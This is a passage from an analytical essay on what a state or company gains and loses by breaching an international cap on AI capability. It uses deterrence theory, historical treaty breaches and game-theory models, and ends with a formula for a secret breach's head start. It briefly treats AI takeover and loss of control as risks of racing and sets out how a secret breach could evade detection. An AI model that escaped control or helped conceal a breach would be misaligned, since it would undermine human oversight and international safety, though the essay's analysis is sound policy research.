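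The gains look larger where the rival's survival is not at stake. Early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and Fearon thinks the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize territory of similar importance. China, for example, might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. Fearon guesses that AGI would on balance favour defenders once several states had it, because attackers have to expose themselves as they cross ground, but a breacher would have it before other states did. Most states also have no nuclear weapons and depend on a nuclear-armed ally's willingness to take risks for them.

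These gains would be substantial. But for a state deciding whether to breach the cap, they would be ordinary gains from a temporary lead, and its rivals could still retaliate in later rounds.

### The pressure to use a lead early

A state that did gain the ability to disarm its rival might keep it only briefly. Winter-Levy and Lalwani call such periods "windows of vulnerability". During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy was unusually good at tracking Soviet submarines, though never good enough for a disarming strike, and it later lost that advantage. An AI lead could open a wider window, and the leading state would have to choose between using an untested capability and letting it lapse.

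The rival knows this, so it may attack first to stop the leader from getting that far. To avoid an attack, the leader would like to promise not to use its advantage, but Patell and Guest identify two reasons why the rival would struggle to believe this promise.

They call the first the power-shift problem. A promise is credible if the penalty for breaking it outweighs the gain, but a decisive advantage changes both. The gain becomes enormous, while penalties that matter now might seem trivial to a state that had grown vastly richer and no longer needed other states' goodwill. Patell and Guest express the condition as m ≥ V, where m is the penalty for breaking the promise and V is what an aggressive state would gain by using its advantage. If that state also expects to lose r by letting the advantage lapse, the penalty has to exceed V + r. If V is 30 and r is 10, for example, a penalty of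 30 is no longer enough, and it has to be above 40.

The type-shift problem is that intentions change. A government may sincerely mean to hold back, but its successor may not, and the government itself may feel differently once it could dominate everyone. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will use its advantage, L what the rival would lose if it did, and c what a preventive war would cost the rival. The rival holds off only if

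p ≤ c/L.

If war would cost it 10 and subjugation 100, it attacks when p is above 10 percent.

In principle, the leader could better show good faith with a deposit that it forfeits by breaking its promise. Paying a large sum up front would not help, because an aggressive state would also pay it to be left alone until it was ready. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them. They also consider weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Both ideas are speculative and politically unlikely, and the rival would need proof that the leader was not hiding other chips or weapons. Delaney raises the possibility of training American AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit.

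Uncertainty makes the problem easier. Suppose the rival thinks there is only an even chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage and, if it can, an even chance that the leader will get one. The rival would then tolerate a 40 percent chance that the leader would use that advantage, instead of 10 percent. If the rival expects the advantage to be temporary, the leader's promise also has to last only until the rival catches up. Rendall and colleagues note that AGI might also help states make binding commitments and monitor arms control.

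A party that has breached a cap will find it harder to reassure its rival. Patell and Guest observe that a reputation for restraint makes assurances more believable, and breaking an agreement to hold back undermines such a reputation. If the party broke the cap in secret, its rival would have good reason to wonder what else it was hiding. Delaney estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China will come to expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone builds superintelligence. That estimate does not assume that the United States broke an agreement, which would presumably raise it.

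### When the breacher is a company

A company has no nuclear forces, so its lead affects the nuclear balance only if a government obtains the technology and turns it into military capability. Doing that takes up part of the head start. Channels for the transfer already exist. Patell and Guest note that the US Defense Department has awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million. But a government that learned of a secret breach only when its rivals did would have had no time to prepare.

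Promises of restraint also become harder to arrange, because the company can't commit its country's armed forces and the government can't vouch for a model it doesn't know exists.

These obstacles limit the company's own commercial gains much less. It can profit while every nuclear arsenal stays intact, so deterrence gives it little reason to keep to the cap. The danger of a nuclear crisis falls mostly on people outside the company, who have no say in whether it breaches the cap.

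## What earlier first moves and treaty breaches gained

Nobody has yet broken an AI capability cap, so evidence about what a breach gains must come from other technologies. In four of the five cases below, a state broke or left a limit on its weapons. In the fifth, the American nuclear monopoly, no limit was in force, but the case shows what one state gained from being the only one with a powerful new weapon.

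| Case | Limit or parity broken | Openly or in secret | Time until a rival responded in kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear monopoly, 1945–49 | Military parity | Openly | 4 years |
| Soviet nuclear tests, 1961 | Informal moratorium | Openly, after secret preparation | 2 weeks underground, nearly 8 months in the atmosphere |
| Soviet biological weapons, from 1973 | Treaty ban | In secret | Never |
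| Japanese naval building, from 1937 | Agreed ratios between fleets | Openly, after giving notice | About 17 months |
| German rearmament, 1920s and 1930s | Limits imposed by the victors of 1918 | In secret, then openly from 1935 | About a year after the announcement |

### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. For most of that time the United States had very few bombs, and its arsenal grew quickly only from 1948. The official figures come from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures but shows the same pattern.

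| Year | Bombs, official count | Bombs, Gartner's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

Delivering the bombs was also difficult. According to the book chapter *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry nuclear weapons before mid-1948, and a team of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a simulated attack. No crew hit its target, and crews typically missed by about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to destroy the target.

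According to a PBS chronology, the military chiefs briefed President Truman in May 1948 on a plan to drop 50 atomic bombs on 20 Soviet cities, and he rejected it. A year later a military committee concluded that even an atomic attack on 70 cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The historian David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, reports that American planners expected to lose most of western Europe at first and then fight their way back, much as in the Second World War. So the United States never used its atomic monopoly to dominate the world partly because of ethical and political scruples, and partly because its planners doubted that the bomb could do it.

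The monopoly did bring smaller gains. It gave the United States enough confidence to promise to defend western Europe, a promise it made formal in the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949. It may also have restrained Stalin, who dropped a demand for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew Soviet troops from Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of the straits to the Black Sea. During the Berlin blockade of 1948 and 1949, Soviet forces let Western aircraft supply the city, although just jamming their radar would have made the airlift much harder. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes part of this caution to the bomb, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered a nuclear response in their decisions over Berlin.

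The American nuclear monopoly did not prevent the Berlin blockade or loosen the Soviet hold on eastern Europe. American negotiators had hoped it would make Stalin more willing to compromise. Holloway argues that it made him more careful about war but less willing to compromise, because concessions might look like weakness and invite more pressure.

Stalin ordered a crash programme two weeks after Hiroshima. The historian Michael Gordin described the information its scientists had in a talk published by the Carnegie Council (2010). They knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Americans had not known when they began. The official history of the American project, published within a week of Hiroshima, showed them which kinds of plants to build and in what order. Spies supplied about 1,000 more pages, which contained the crucial information that a plutonium bomb needs an implosion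 design. Gordin thinks espionage mattered less than most people assume, because so much was public.

American forecasts of how long their lead would last ranged from two years to forty, and some people thought it would never end. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, settled on 20 years, partly because he had secretly bought up 97 percent of the world's known uranium. Uranium was the Soviet project's bottleneck, and the first test came 20 months after the Soviet government's target date. But the shortage delayed the Soviet bomb by far less than Groves expected, because prospectors had hardly looked for uranium before 1939 and there was more to find. A party that breached an AI cap because it controlled the supply of chips could similarly overestimate how long its lead would last.

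The Soviet test surprised even the people who had roughly predicted its date, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. The United States then regained the lead by testing a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one three years later. By 1962 the Americans had about 27,000 nuclear weapons to the Soviets' 3,300, yet by Holloway's account neither side believed it could strike first and escape retaliation.

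Talks at the United Nations on placing atomic energy under international control failed after 1946, and the United States stopped sharing nuclear research with Britain, which then built its own bomb. The American nuclear monopoly was only one cause of the failed talks, since relations between the wartime allies were getting worse anyway.

### The Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961

The nuclear test moratorium is a closer parallel to an AI cap, because it held back two rivals at once and limited the development of a technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped testing in late 1958, without a treaty or inspections. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Nikita Khrushchev promised in January 1960 not to resume unless Western countries did. France, which had never joined the moratorium, tested three bombs that year, so it was debatable whether the promise still bound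 him. Khrushchev announced on 31 August 1961 that Soviet tests would resume, and the first explosion followed the next day.

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* counts the tests on each side:

| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |

The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test, but mostly with small underground explosions in Nevada. It did not resume atmospheric tests, which it needed to study the effects of explosions at high altitude, until late April 1962. The Soviet Union had announced its breach openly, but most of its head start came from preparing in secret. The United States had caught up in the total number of tests by the end of 1963. Test counts are only a rough guide to progress, since scientists can learn more from one well-designed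 experiment than from ten routine ones.

American scientists had estimated the value of such a breach just before it happened. In July 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky considered what would follow if the Soviet Union tested secretly underground while the United States did not test. According to the State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing*, the Soviet Union could gain technological superiority in as little as three to four years of extensive testing. If both countries tested, they would probably reach about the same level fairly soon. The panel therefore expected a breach to bring an advantage only if the other side did not respond for years.

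The later evidence mostly supports this. A second panel, under the physicist Hans Bethe, called several of the new Soviet devices impressive. But the State Department's *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group* says the Soviet Union would need more tests to match American technology for light warheads. A White House paper from early 1962, in the State Department's published records, found significant Soviet advances, especially in knowledge of weapons effects and in missile defence, but "no immediate danger". Many government experts thought it would have been safe enough for both sides to stop testing again at that point. A committee later wrote that the advances from the 1962 tests were "not of major significance" for Soviet military capabilities, according to the State Department's *Addendum to December 20 Report of NSAM 205 Committee*.

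These assessments are all American and based largely on radioactive debris, so they could have missed something. They also measure only technical gains. The State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* interpreted the tests as a show of strength, intended to win concessions over Berlin after milder gestures had failed. The West did not give up Berlin, so the political gain was small too.

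President Kennedy's advisers considered returning to an informal moratorium while keeping American laboratories ready to test. They rejected this partly because good scientists "simply will not keep their minds on problems" that they can work on only if somebody else breaks an agreement. Under an AI cap, a rival's best researchers could likewise lose interest and move to other work. The rival would then take longer to respond to a breach than one would expect from its chips and unused methods.

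The White House paper also judged the prospects for a test ban treaty worse than at any time since 1958, which proved too pessimistic. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all tests except underground ones. This avoided the old dispute over inspections, because other countries can detect atmospheric tests from a distance. The breach had interrupted cooperation on atmospheric testing for less than two years, though underground tests went on for decades.

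### The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that secrecy alone does not make a breach valuable. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning such weapons in 1972 and a year later set up Biopreparat, a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as cover for weapons work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes some forty sites, including a dozen major complexes, with the staff split about evenly between developing weapons and working on cures and antidotes.

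Before the Biological Weapons Convention, both superpowers had used selective breeding to make germs hardier and more dangerous, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US House of Representatives. After the convention, Soviet scientists also used genetic engineering. Chas (2022) recounts that the Soviet military also developed virulent strains of smallpox and mass-produced the virus as a weapon.

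The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and other governments did not learn the scale of the Soviet programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, the research director of one of its facilities, defected to Britain in 1989, about 16 years into the breach. The breach gave the Soviet Union a large lead in biological weapons, since the United States had renounced them in 1969.

Yet the Soviet Union got no obvious benefit in return. A secret weapon can't deter an attack or win concessions, and revealing it would have exposed the breach. Using it against a nuclear power would have risked nuclear retaliation, and the Soviet Union already had more than enough force against weaker enemies. The programme might still have had military value in a major war, but it took up many of the country's best biologists for an advantage the Soviet Union never used.

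Stored smallpox produces nothing until somebody uses it. An AI breach might not have this weakness, because a hidden AI system could do research, find flaws in a rival's software or advise on strategy without outsiders knowing it existed.

Britain and the United States pressed Moscow privately to end the programme and did not restart their own. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and ordered it to stop. The damage to trust has lasted much longer. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote the standard history of the programme, say that Russia may still maintain parts of an offensive programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their book, *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

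The same history suggests that Soviet leaders may not have thought they were getting ahead. In the late 1960s the US government ran a disinformation campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons programme. This may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the United States had never given up such weapons. If so, part of the Soviet motive was fear of being the only side to comply, and the size of the expected gain mattered less.

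### Japan's exit from the naval treaties

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain had. The London treaty of 1930 set ratios for smaller warships. In 1934 the Japanese navy asked for a drastic revision. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) examines why the government agreed to something so risky. Japan's delegates left the next naval conference on 15 January 1936, and the limits on Japan expired at the end of that year. Japan had given the notice that the treaties required, so its exit was legal and not a breach.

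Hardly anyone was alarmed. A Japanese spokesman quoted in the newspaper report *Naval Policy* did not expect a naval building race. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, American and British leaders thought they would win a race if one began.

Japan gained the freedom to build what it liked and to conceal it. In a telegram signed by Ambassador Grew, the American embassy in Tokyo doubted that Japanese naval officials would reveal anything about their building plans. Japan used this freedom to build the two *Yamato*-class battleships, the largest ever, each nearly twice the old limit of 35,000 tons, but American aircraft sank both.

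The National Interest's *Yamato-Class* describes an escalator clause that also let the remaining treaty powers exceed the old limits. The US Congress authorized a fleet about 20 percent larger in May 1938 and a further expansion of about 70 percent in July 1940. The fall of France prompted the second increase at least as much as Japan did. But large warships take years to build, so most of the new American ships were still unfinished when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Japanese leaders knew that their position at sea would get worse every year after that, so whatever lead they had gave them a reason to fight early.

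In the long run, Japan's exit removed limits that had helped it more than the ratio suggests. The ratio allowed Japan a fleet 60 percent the size of the American one, which was better than it could expect from an unrestricted race against a country with several times its industrial output. The Washington treaty had also prevented the United States from building up its bases in the western Pacific. Fatton calls the rejection of arms control a decisive step towards the Pacific War, which Japan lost completely.

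This suggests that a weaker party to an AI cap can gain a lot from complying if the cap restrains a richer rival, even when the weaker party resents the terms. It also suggests that the weaker party may leave anyway. The Japanese navy thought the ratio was unfair and dangerous, and a party that misjudges what it would lose may break a cap even when complying is in its own interest.

### German rearmament under Versailles

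German rearmament shifted the balance of power. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned conscription, tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Germany evaded these limits on a small scale from the start, and in the 1920s it secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. In March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany had an air force and would reintroduce conscription.

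The other powers protested but did little. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy up to 35 percent the size of the British one, and in March 1936 nobody resisted when German troops entered the demilitarized Rhineland. Britain began rearming seriously at about the same time, but too slowly to stop Germany from expanding. By the summer of 1940 Germany had taken Austria and Czechoslovakia without a major war and conquered Poland and France, and a government judging the breach then would have thought it a triumph. Five years later Germany had lost everything it had gained, and its enemies occupied the whole country.

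The victors had imposed the limits on Germany without accepting any themselves, which made breaking them more attractive than breaking a mutual cap would be. The treaty described German disarmament as a first step towards a general limitation of arms, but that limitation never came. In Telser's terms, Germany therefore had no restraint by its rivals to lose by breaching the treaty.

Germany also began by catching up with countries that already had large armies, not by overtaking rivals that were standing still. It caught up only because those countries let it. They could easily have stopped it in 1935, but doing so had become much harder by 1939. Perhaps the nearest equivalent in AI is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which hold back only one side. If China saw a cap as similarly one-sided, it would have little reason to comply.

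### Why the record may mislead

These cases are not a fair sample of the situations in which states might have agreed on a limit, so they don't show that breaches rarely bring lasting gains. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this point about treaties in general. States usually comply with treaties, but often because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. High compliance therefore doesn't show that states would also keep an agreement that required real sacrifice.

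Suppose states could agree on 100 different limits. A party would gain 1 unit by breaking any of 50 of them and 10 units by breaking any of the other 50, an average of 5.5. If the states sign 45 of the agreements with the small gain and only 5 of those with the large gain, the average gain from breaking a signed agreement is 1.9. A historian who studied only signed agreements would underestimate the average gain across all 100 limits by almost two thirds.

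The history of the atomic bomb fits this pattern. In 1946 many people expected the weapon to be decisive, and the attempt at international control failed, so there was no agreement to break. The test moratorium came 12 years later, when both sides had large arsenals and another round of tests could change little. Coe and Vaynman explain the rarity of arms control differently. To be sure of compliance, a state needs to see much of what its rival is doing, but the rival may not be safe if it reveals that much. This problem would also prevent some agreements, including ones that a state would gain little by breaking.

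Selection can also distort the picture in the other direction. States and others breach agreements when they think it worthwhile, so the breaches that happened may have been more tempting than a typical breach of the same agreements would have been. But the record omits breaches that nobody discovered, and those may have gained the most. With only five cases, chosen because they are well known, nobody can tell how far these errors cancel out.

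A lead in AI might also grow by itself, through automated research or reinvested income, unlike a lead in any of these weapons. Bombs and battleships don't do research or earn money. The Soviet Union took about four years to match the first American atomic bomb and three to match the hydrogen bomb, so the American lead in time did not grow even though the United States spent heavily to extend it.

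Other differences make AI look less promising for a breacher. The atomic bomb was a usable weapon as soon as it worked, but a better AI model usually is not. A rival could also steal a model's weights, while nobody could steal a fleet or a uranium enrichment plant. Americans trying to predict when their nuclear monopoly would end could compare two earlier bomb projects, their own, which succeeded in three and a half years, and Germany's, which failed. A party deciding whether to break an AI cap would have no example of a rival catching up with a technology that improves itself.

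## What a breach costs the party that commits it

Even if no rival ever reacts, a party that breaches the cap risks building a system it can't control. It also gives up the cap's benefits, which could include shared safety work, trade, stability and trust in later agreements. Its rivals may respond by racing, imposing sanctions or attacking. In the condition for a self-enforcing cap, the risk of losing control lowers T, the payoff from breaching alone, while lost cooperation and retaliation widen the gap between K and R.

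### Danger and lost cooperation

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain the danger with a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. At any time, a developer can safely handle systems only up to a certain level of capability. Safety research raises that level, while ordinary AI research makes the developer's systems more capable. Tests can show the developer that it is about to exceed the safe level, but this helps only if the developer is able to stop, and a party that has broken a cap to get ahead has a strong reason to keep going.

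A breacher that develops AI twice as fast has half as long to study each generation of systems, or to use it for safety research, before the next one arrives. A secret breacher would also have to do this work without outside evaluators or help from other developers.

A party that breached the cap and kept control of its system would still face other dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes: an AI takeover, misuse by the people who control the AI, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to AI that people accept. Technical safety work alone could prevent only the takeover. If each catastrophe had a 5 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent. The breacher should count only the risk it adds by going early, since a gradual handover, for example, could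 happen over decades whoever went first.

The same paper suggests that rivals could work together to develop safety techniques, prevent misuse, prepare society for advanced AI and verify each other's compliance. But a breach can end only cooperation that already exists, and President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety. At first, then, a party that breached a cap between the two countries would mostly lose benefits it hoped to get later. It would have more to lose once joint work had built up. The historical evidence on lost trust is mixed. The Soviet return to nuclear testing interrupted cooperation for less than two years, while suspicion about the secret Soviet biological weapons programme has continued since the Soviet Union ended.

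### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions of people who want to race to superintelligence and argue that these assumptions count against racing. The argument has six steps:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage over every other military, including those with nuclear weapons.
2. States act rationally, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. If they didn't, there would be no rival to race against.
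3. A state that sees a rival approaching such an advantage therefore has reason to attack before the rival gets there.
4. A system that could defeat every military could also defeat its owner if it escaped control. To outrun all rivals it would have to improve extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.
5. Even under control, the system would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.
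6. A state that understands all this would prefer that nobody built superintelligence, and would build it only if it expected a rival to.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might avoid being attacked. Its rivals might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then it would have no reason to race them. It might hide the project, but its data centres, energy use and researchers would probably reveal it. Or its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be very close, with no time to spare for safety. Also, if rivals can steal the research by spying, the breacher loses its lead, and if they can't, they have more reason to attack.

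The argument is strongest against a party that hopes for dominance, because the danger grows with the size of the expected gain. If the party expects its AI to overpower every rival, it should also account for what rivals would do to prevent that. In the earlier worked example, complying was worth 10 and permanent dominance 30. If war, loss of control or a coup would leave the breacher with nothing, then even a party certain to build the system first would need better than a one-in-three chance of avoiding all three for a breach to be worth more than complying. If the three chances are equal, it would need a better than roughly 69 percent chance of avoiding each, given that it has avoided the others so far.

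A party with smaller aims has less to fear. A company that wants the best product for six months doesn't need a system that can defeat armies, and hardly anybody would go to war over a better product. Between states, a modest lead may be worth little. Lawfare describes the military competition between the United States and China as having no finish line and "only minimal rewards for temporarily gaining the lead". To win for good, a state would have to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it with annihilation. A state therefore risks little by breaching if it settles for a small gain, but it risks much more if it tries to make its lead permanent.

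Katzke and Futerman also leave out part of the temptation to breach. They treat states as seeking only security, so a state gains nothing by dominating a rival that poses no threat. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake might accept the risks. The concentration of power that endangers a country's institutions may also appeal to those who would hold that power, and they could be the same people who decide whether to breach.

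### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. The difference is that in a trust dilemma, a player whose rival holds back does best by holding back too.

In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side gets 10 if both cooperate, 2 if it defects alone, 1 if both defect and 0 if it cooperates alone. A side should then cooperate if it thinks the other is more than about 11 percent likely to cooperate.

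Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion in stages, starting from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume:

| One side's payoff if | Advocates' view | Adding the dangers of a race | Adding doubts about dominance | Adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The other races alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

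Only the order of the payoffs matters here, and it determines which losses can deter a breach. Lowering the payoff of a mutual race from 2 to 1 still leaves a prisoner's dilemma, because racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. The game changes only when racing alone becomes less valuable or cooperation becomes more valuable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum arguably set the lone racer's payoff too high, since they lower it only for doubts about dominance and not for the racer's own risk of losing control or provoking an attack.

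*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a blog post, quotes someone who holds the opposite view: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." A simple calculation helps to compare the two positions. Let mutual restraint be worth 0. A party that builds superintelligence while the other holds back gains W if it keeps control and loses D if it doesn't. If p is its chance of losing control, building alone is worthwhile when

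p < W / (W + D).

If disaster is as bad as winning is good, only a risk of disaster above 50 percent deters the party. That threshold falls to 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad, and to 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The game in Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment also changes type as the risk of a setback rises. In a single round, two players get 2 points each if both choose Unsafe and 1 each if both choose Safe. Without the risk of a setback, both therefore do better if they both choose Unsafe, a pattern called Deadlock. Over a whole game, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback. With a maximum risk of 10 percent, that comes to about 61, so both still do better with Unsafe. With a maximum risk of 60 percent, it comes to about 27, so both would do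 better with Safe.

RAND's work doesn't treat the race as a single type of game either. Abraham and colleagues put the prisoner's dilemma in their title, but their model also produces a coordination game when coming second is worth enough. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

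Company leaders' public statements fit the trust dilemma, but they don't show what a company would do if it could safely cheat. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both favoured a pause if every competitor would pause too. Saying so didn't commit either company to pausing, and a leader in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race.

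### Preventive attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state will disable any rival AI project that threatens its survival, and that fear of such attacks will discourage states from starting these projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The attacker doesn't need to know whether its rival can control the new system, because the attacker would be in danger either way.

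The cost to the breacher would depend on the kind of attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes attacks of increasing severity, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip supply chains. Its precedents include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's. Neither target had nuclear weapons, so the attackers risked much less than China would by attacking the United States. Delaney's version of the list ends with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which could wreck electronics across the United States and set AI back by years.

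Delaney puts the chance that such threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months at roughly 25 percent. This is the product of three judgements about an American attempt to build superintelligence alone:

- a 70 percent chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the attempt succeeds,
- a 60 percent chance that China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months,
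- a 60 percent chance that the United States then backs down.

A six-month delay could erase a six-month head start. But if that happened only a quarter of the time, the breacher would still keep three quarters of its head start on average, so the delay alone is a fairly weak deterrent. The cases in which the United States doesn't back down could do the breacher far more harm. Delaney's figures imply a 42 percent chance of an effective attack, including a 17 percent chance that the attack is effective and the United States presses on. If one in ten of those confrontations became a major war, the breacher would face a 1.7 percent chance of a major war.

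These are one analyst's guesses, and they don't assume a cap is in force. A cap could make an attack more likely by giving China a clear line to enforce, which Delaney thinks is missing now. A secret breach, or one that crossed the line in many small steps, might provoke no attack.

Sanctions would be a more believable response to a small breach than war. Katzke and Futerman expect the fear of war to make formal enforcement largely unnecessary. That is plausible for an open attempt to build superintelligence, but nobody would believe a threat of war over a model slightly past the limit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but they find few concrete proposals and think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to react to quite small violations.

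### When the cost fails to deter

A small breach might win much of the prize at little risk. Suppose a large breach has an 80 percent chance of winning a prize worth 30 and a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster with a loss of 100. Its expected value is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 4. A small breach that wins half the prize at a tenth of the risk has an expected value of 0.98 × 15 − 0.02 × 100 = 12.7, about three times as much.

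Whether a party can gain much from a small breach at little risk depends on how danger rises past the cap. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, allows the risk either to jump as soon as capability passes what safety research can support or to rise gradually from zero. A small breach is nearly free of danger only in the gradual case. It may also lead to more breaches, as rivals respond in kind and the first party moves again. Ten steps with a 2 percent risk each carry a combined risk of about 18 percent. Half the prize is a reasonable guess at what a small breach would gain a company seeking customers, but it is too high for a state seeking dominance, which a slightly better model won't bring.

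A party may also think that the risk is low, or that its own safety work is better than its rivals'. Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 percent risk. At that level, with winner-take-all stakes and little technological uncertainty (σ = 0.1), one of two equal states keeps a mutual pause if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the state believed that its safety work had cut the risk to 5 percent without slowing it down, it would keep the pause only if a catastrophe would be more than about 6.8 times as bad.

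That belief might be correct, but there is reason to doubt it. When several parties estimate the risk differently, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to breach, and that estimate is also the most likely to be too low. Sharing test results could bring the estimates closer together. Abraham and colleagues think that the incentives will favour acceleration until countries coordinate based on a common understanding of the risks.

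The risk of a shared catastrophe deters only parties that believe in it. Roussel and colleagues argue that this belief is spreading. They cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 percent of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks. But much of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it doesn't show how much risk a government would accept. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and their companies went on building more capable systems.

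Even a party that believes in the danger may count only its own share of the harm. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster costs each firm only its future profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. Political leaders may consider only what happens before the next election. The threat of attack could still deter such parties, because whether they are attacked depends on what their rivals believe. A rival that fears being dominated could destroy a government's data centres even if that government dismisses loss of control as science fiction.

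Finally, a party that expects the cap to collapse anyway has less to lose by breaching it first. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. The United States considers these outcomes equally bad, so it builds. If inspections convinced it that the chance of China building was below 10 percent, holding back would become the safer choice.

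*Racing to Ruin* applies this reasoning to two firms that each decide when to stop development for good. Each suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. Fudenberg and Koh find that if this suspicion is strong enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational and would gladly stop together. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race until disaster strikes. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. A firm that stops in this model can't start again, so stopping first is riskier than keeping to a cap, which a party can abandon if its rival does.

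Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a party that races makes its rival more likely to race too. They don't say what a party should do if its rival will race whatever happens. But if a party isn't sure its rival would race anyway, its breach could end a cap that would otherwise have lasted.

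## How detection, response time and the height of the cap set the prize

Negotiators can influence how much a party would gain by breaching a cap first. They can choose how closely to inspect data centres, how quickly the parties may resume development, and how far below dangerous systems to set the limit. The gain also depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, which they cannot choose.

### The length of the head start

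A secret breach gives a head start, measured in months of full-speed progress, of

(relative speed of the secret project × months undetected) + months rivals need to restart.

Suppose a secret project runs at a fifth of full speed for ten months before its rivals find it, and the rivals then need a month to restart. The head start is 0.2 × 10 + 1 = 3 months. The last term assumes that the breacher goes to full speed as soon as its rivals find out, since it has nothing left to hide. In this example, a month of restarting adds as much to the head start as five months of secrecy. If the rivals found the project after five months, the head start would fall to two months. It would rise to five months if they found the project after ten months but needed three months to restart.

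Gan assumes that, at a given level of capability, research speed rises with the square root of computing power. A party that secretly used 4 percent of its normal research computing would therefore do research at a fifth of full speed, and one that used 25 percent would do it at half speed. Small projects would be slower than this if research depends on very large experiments.

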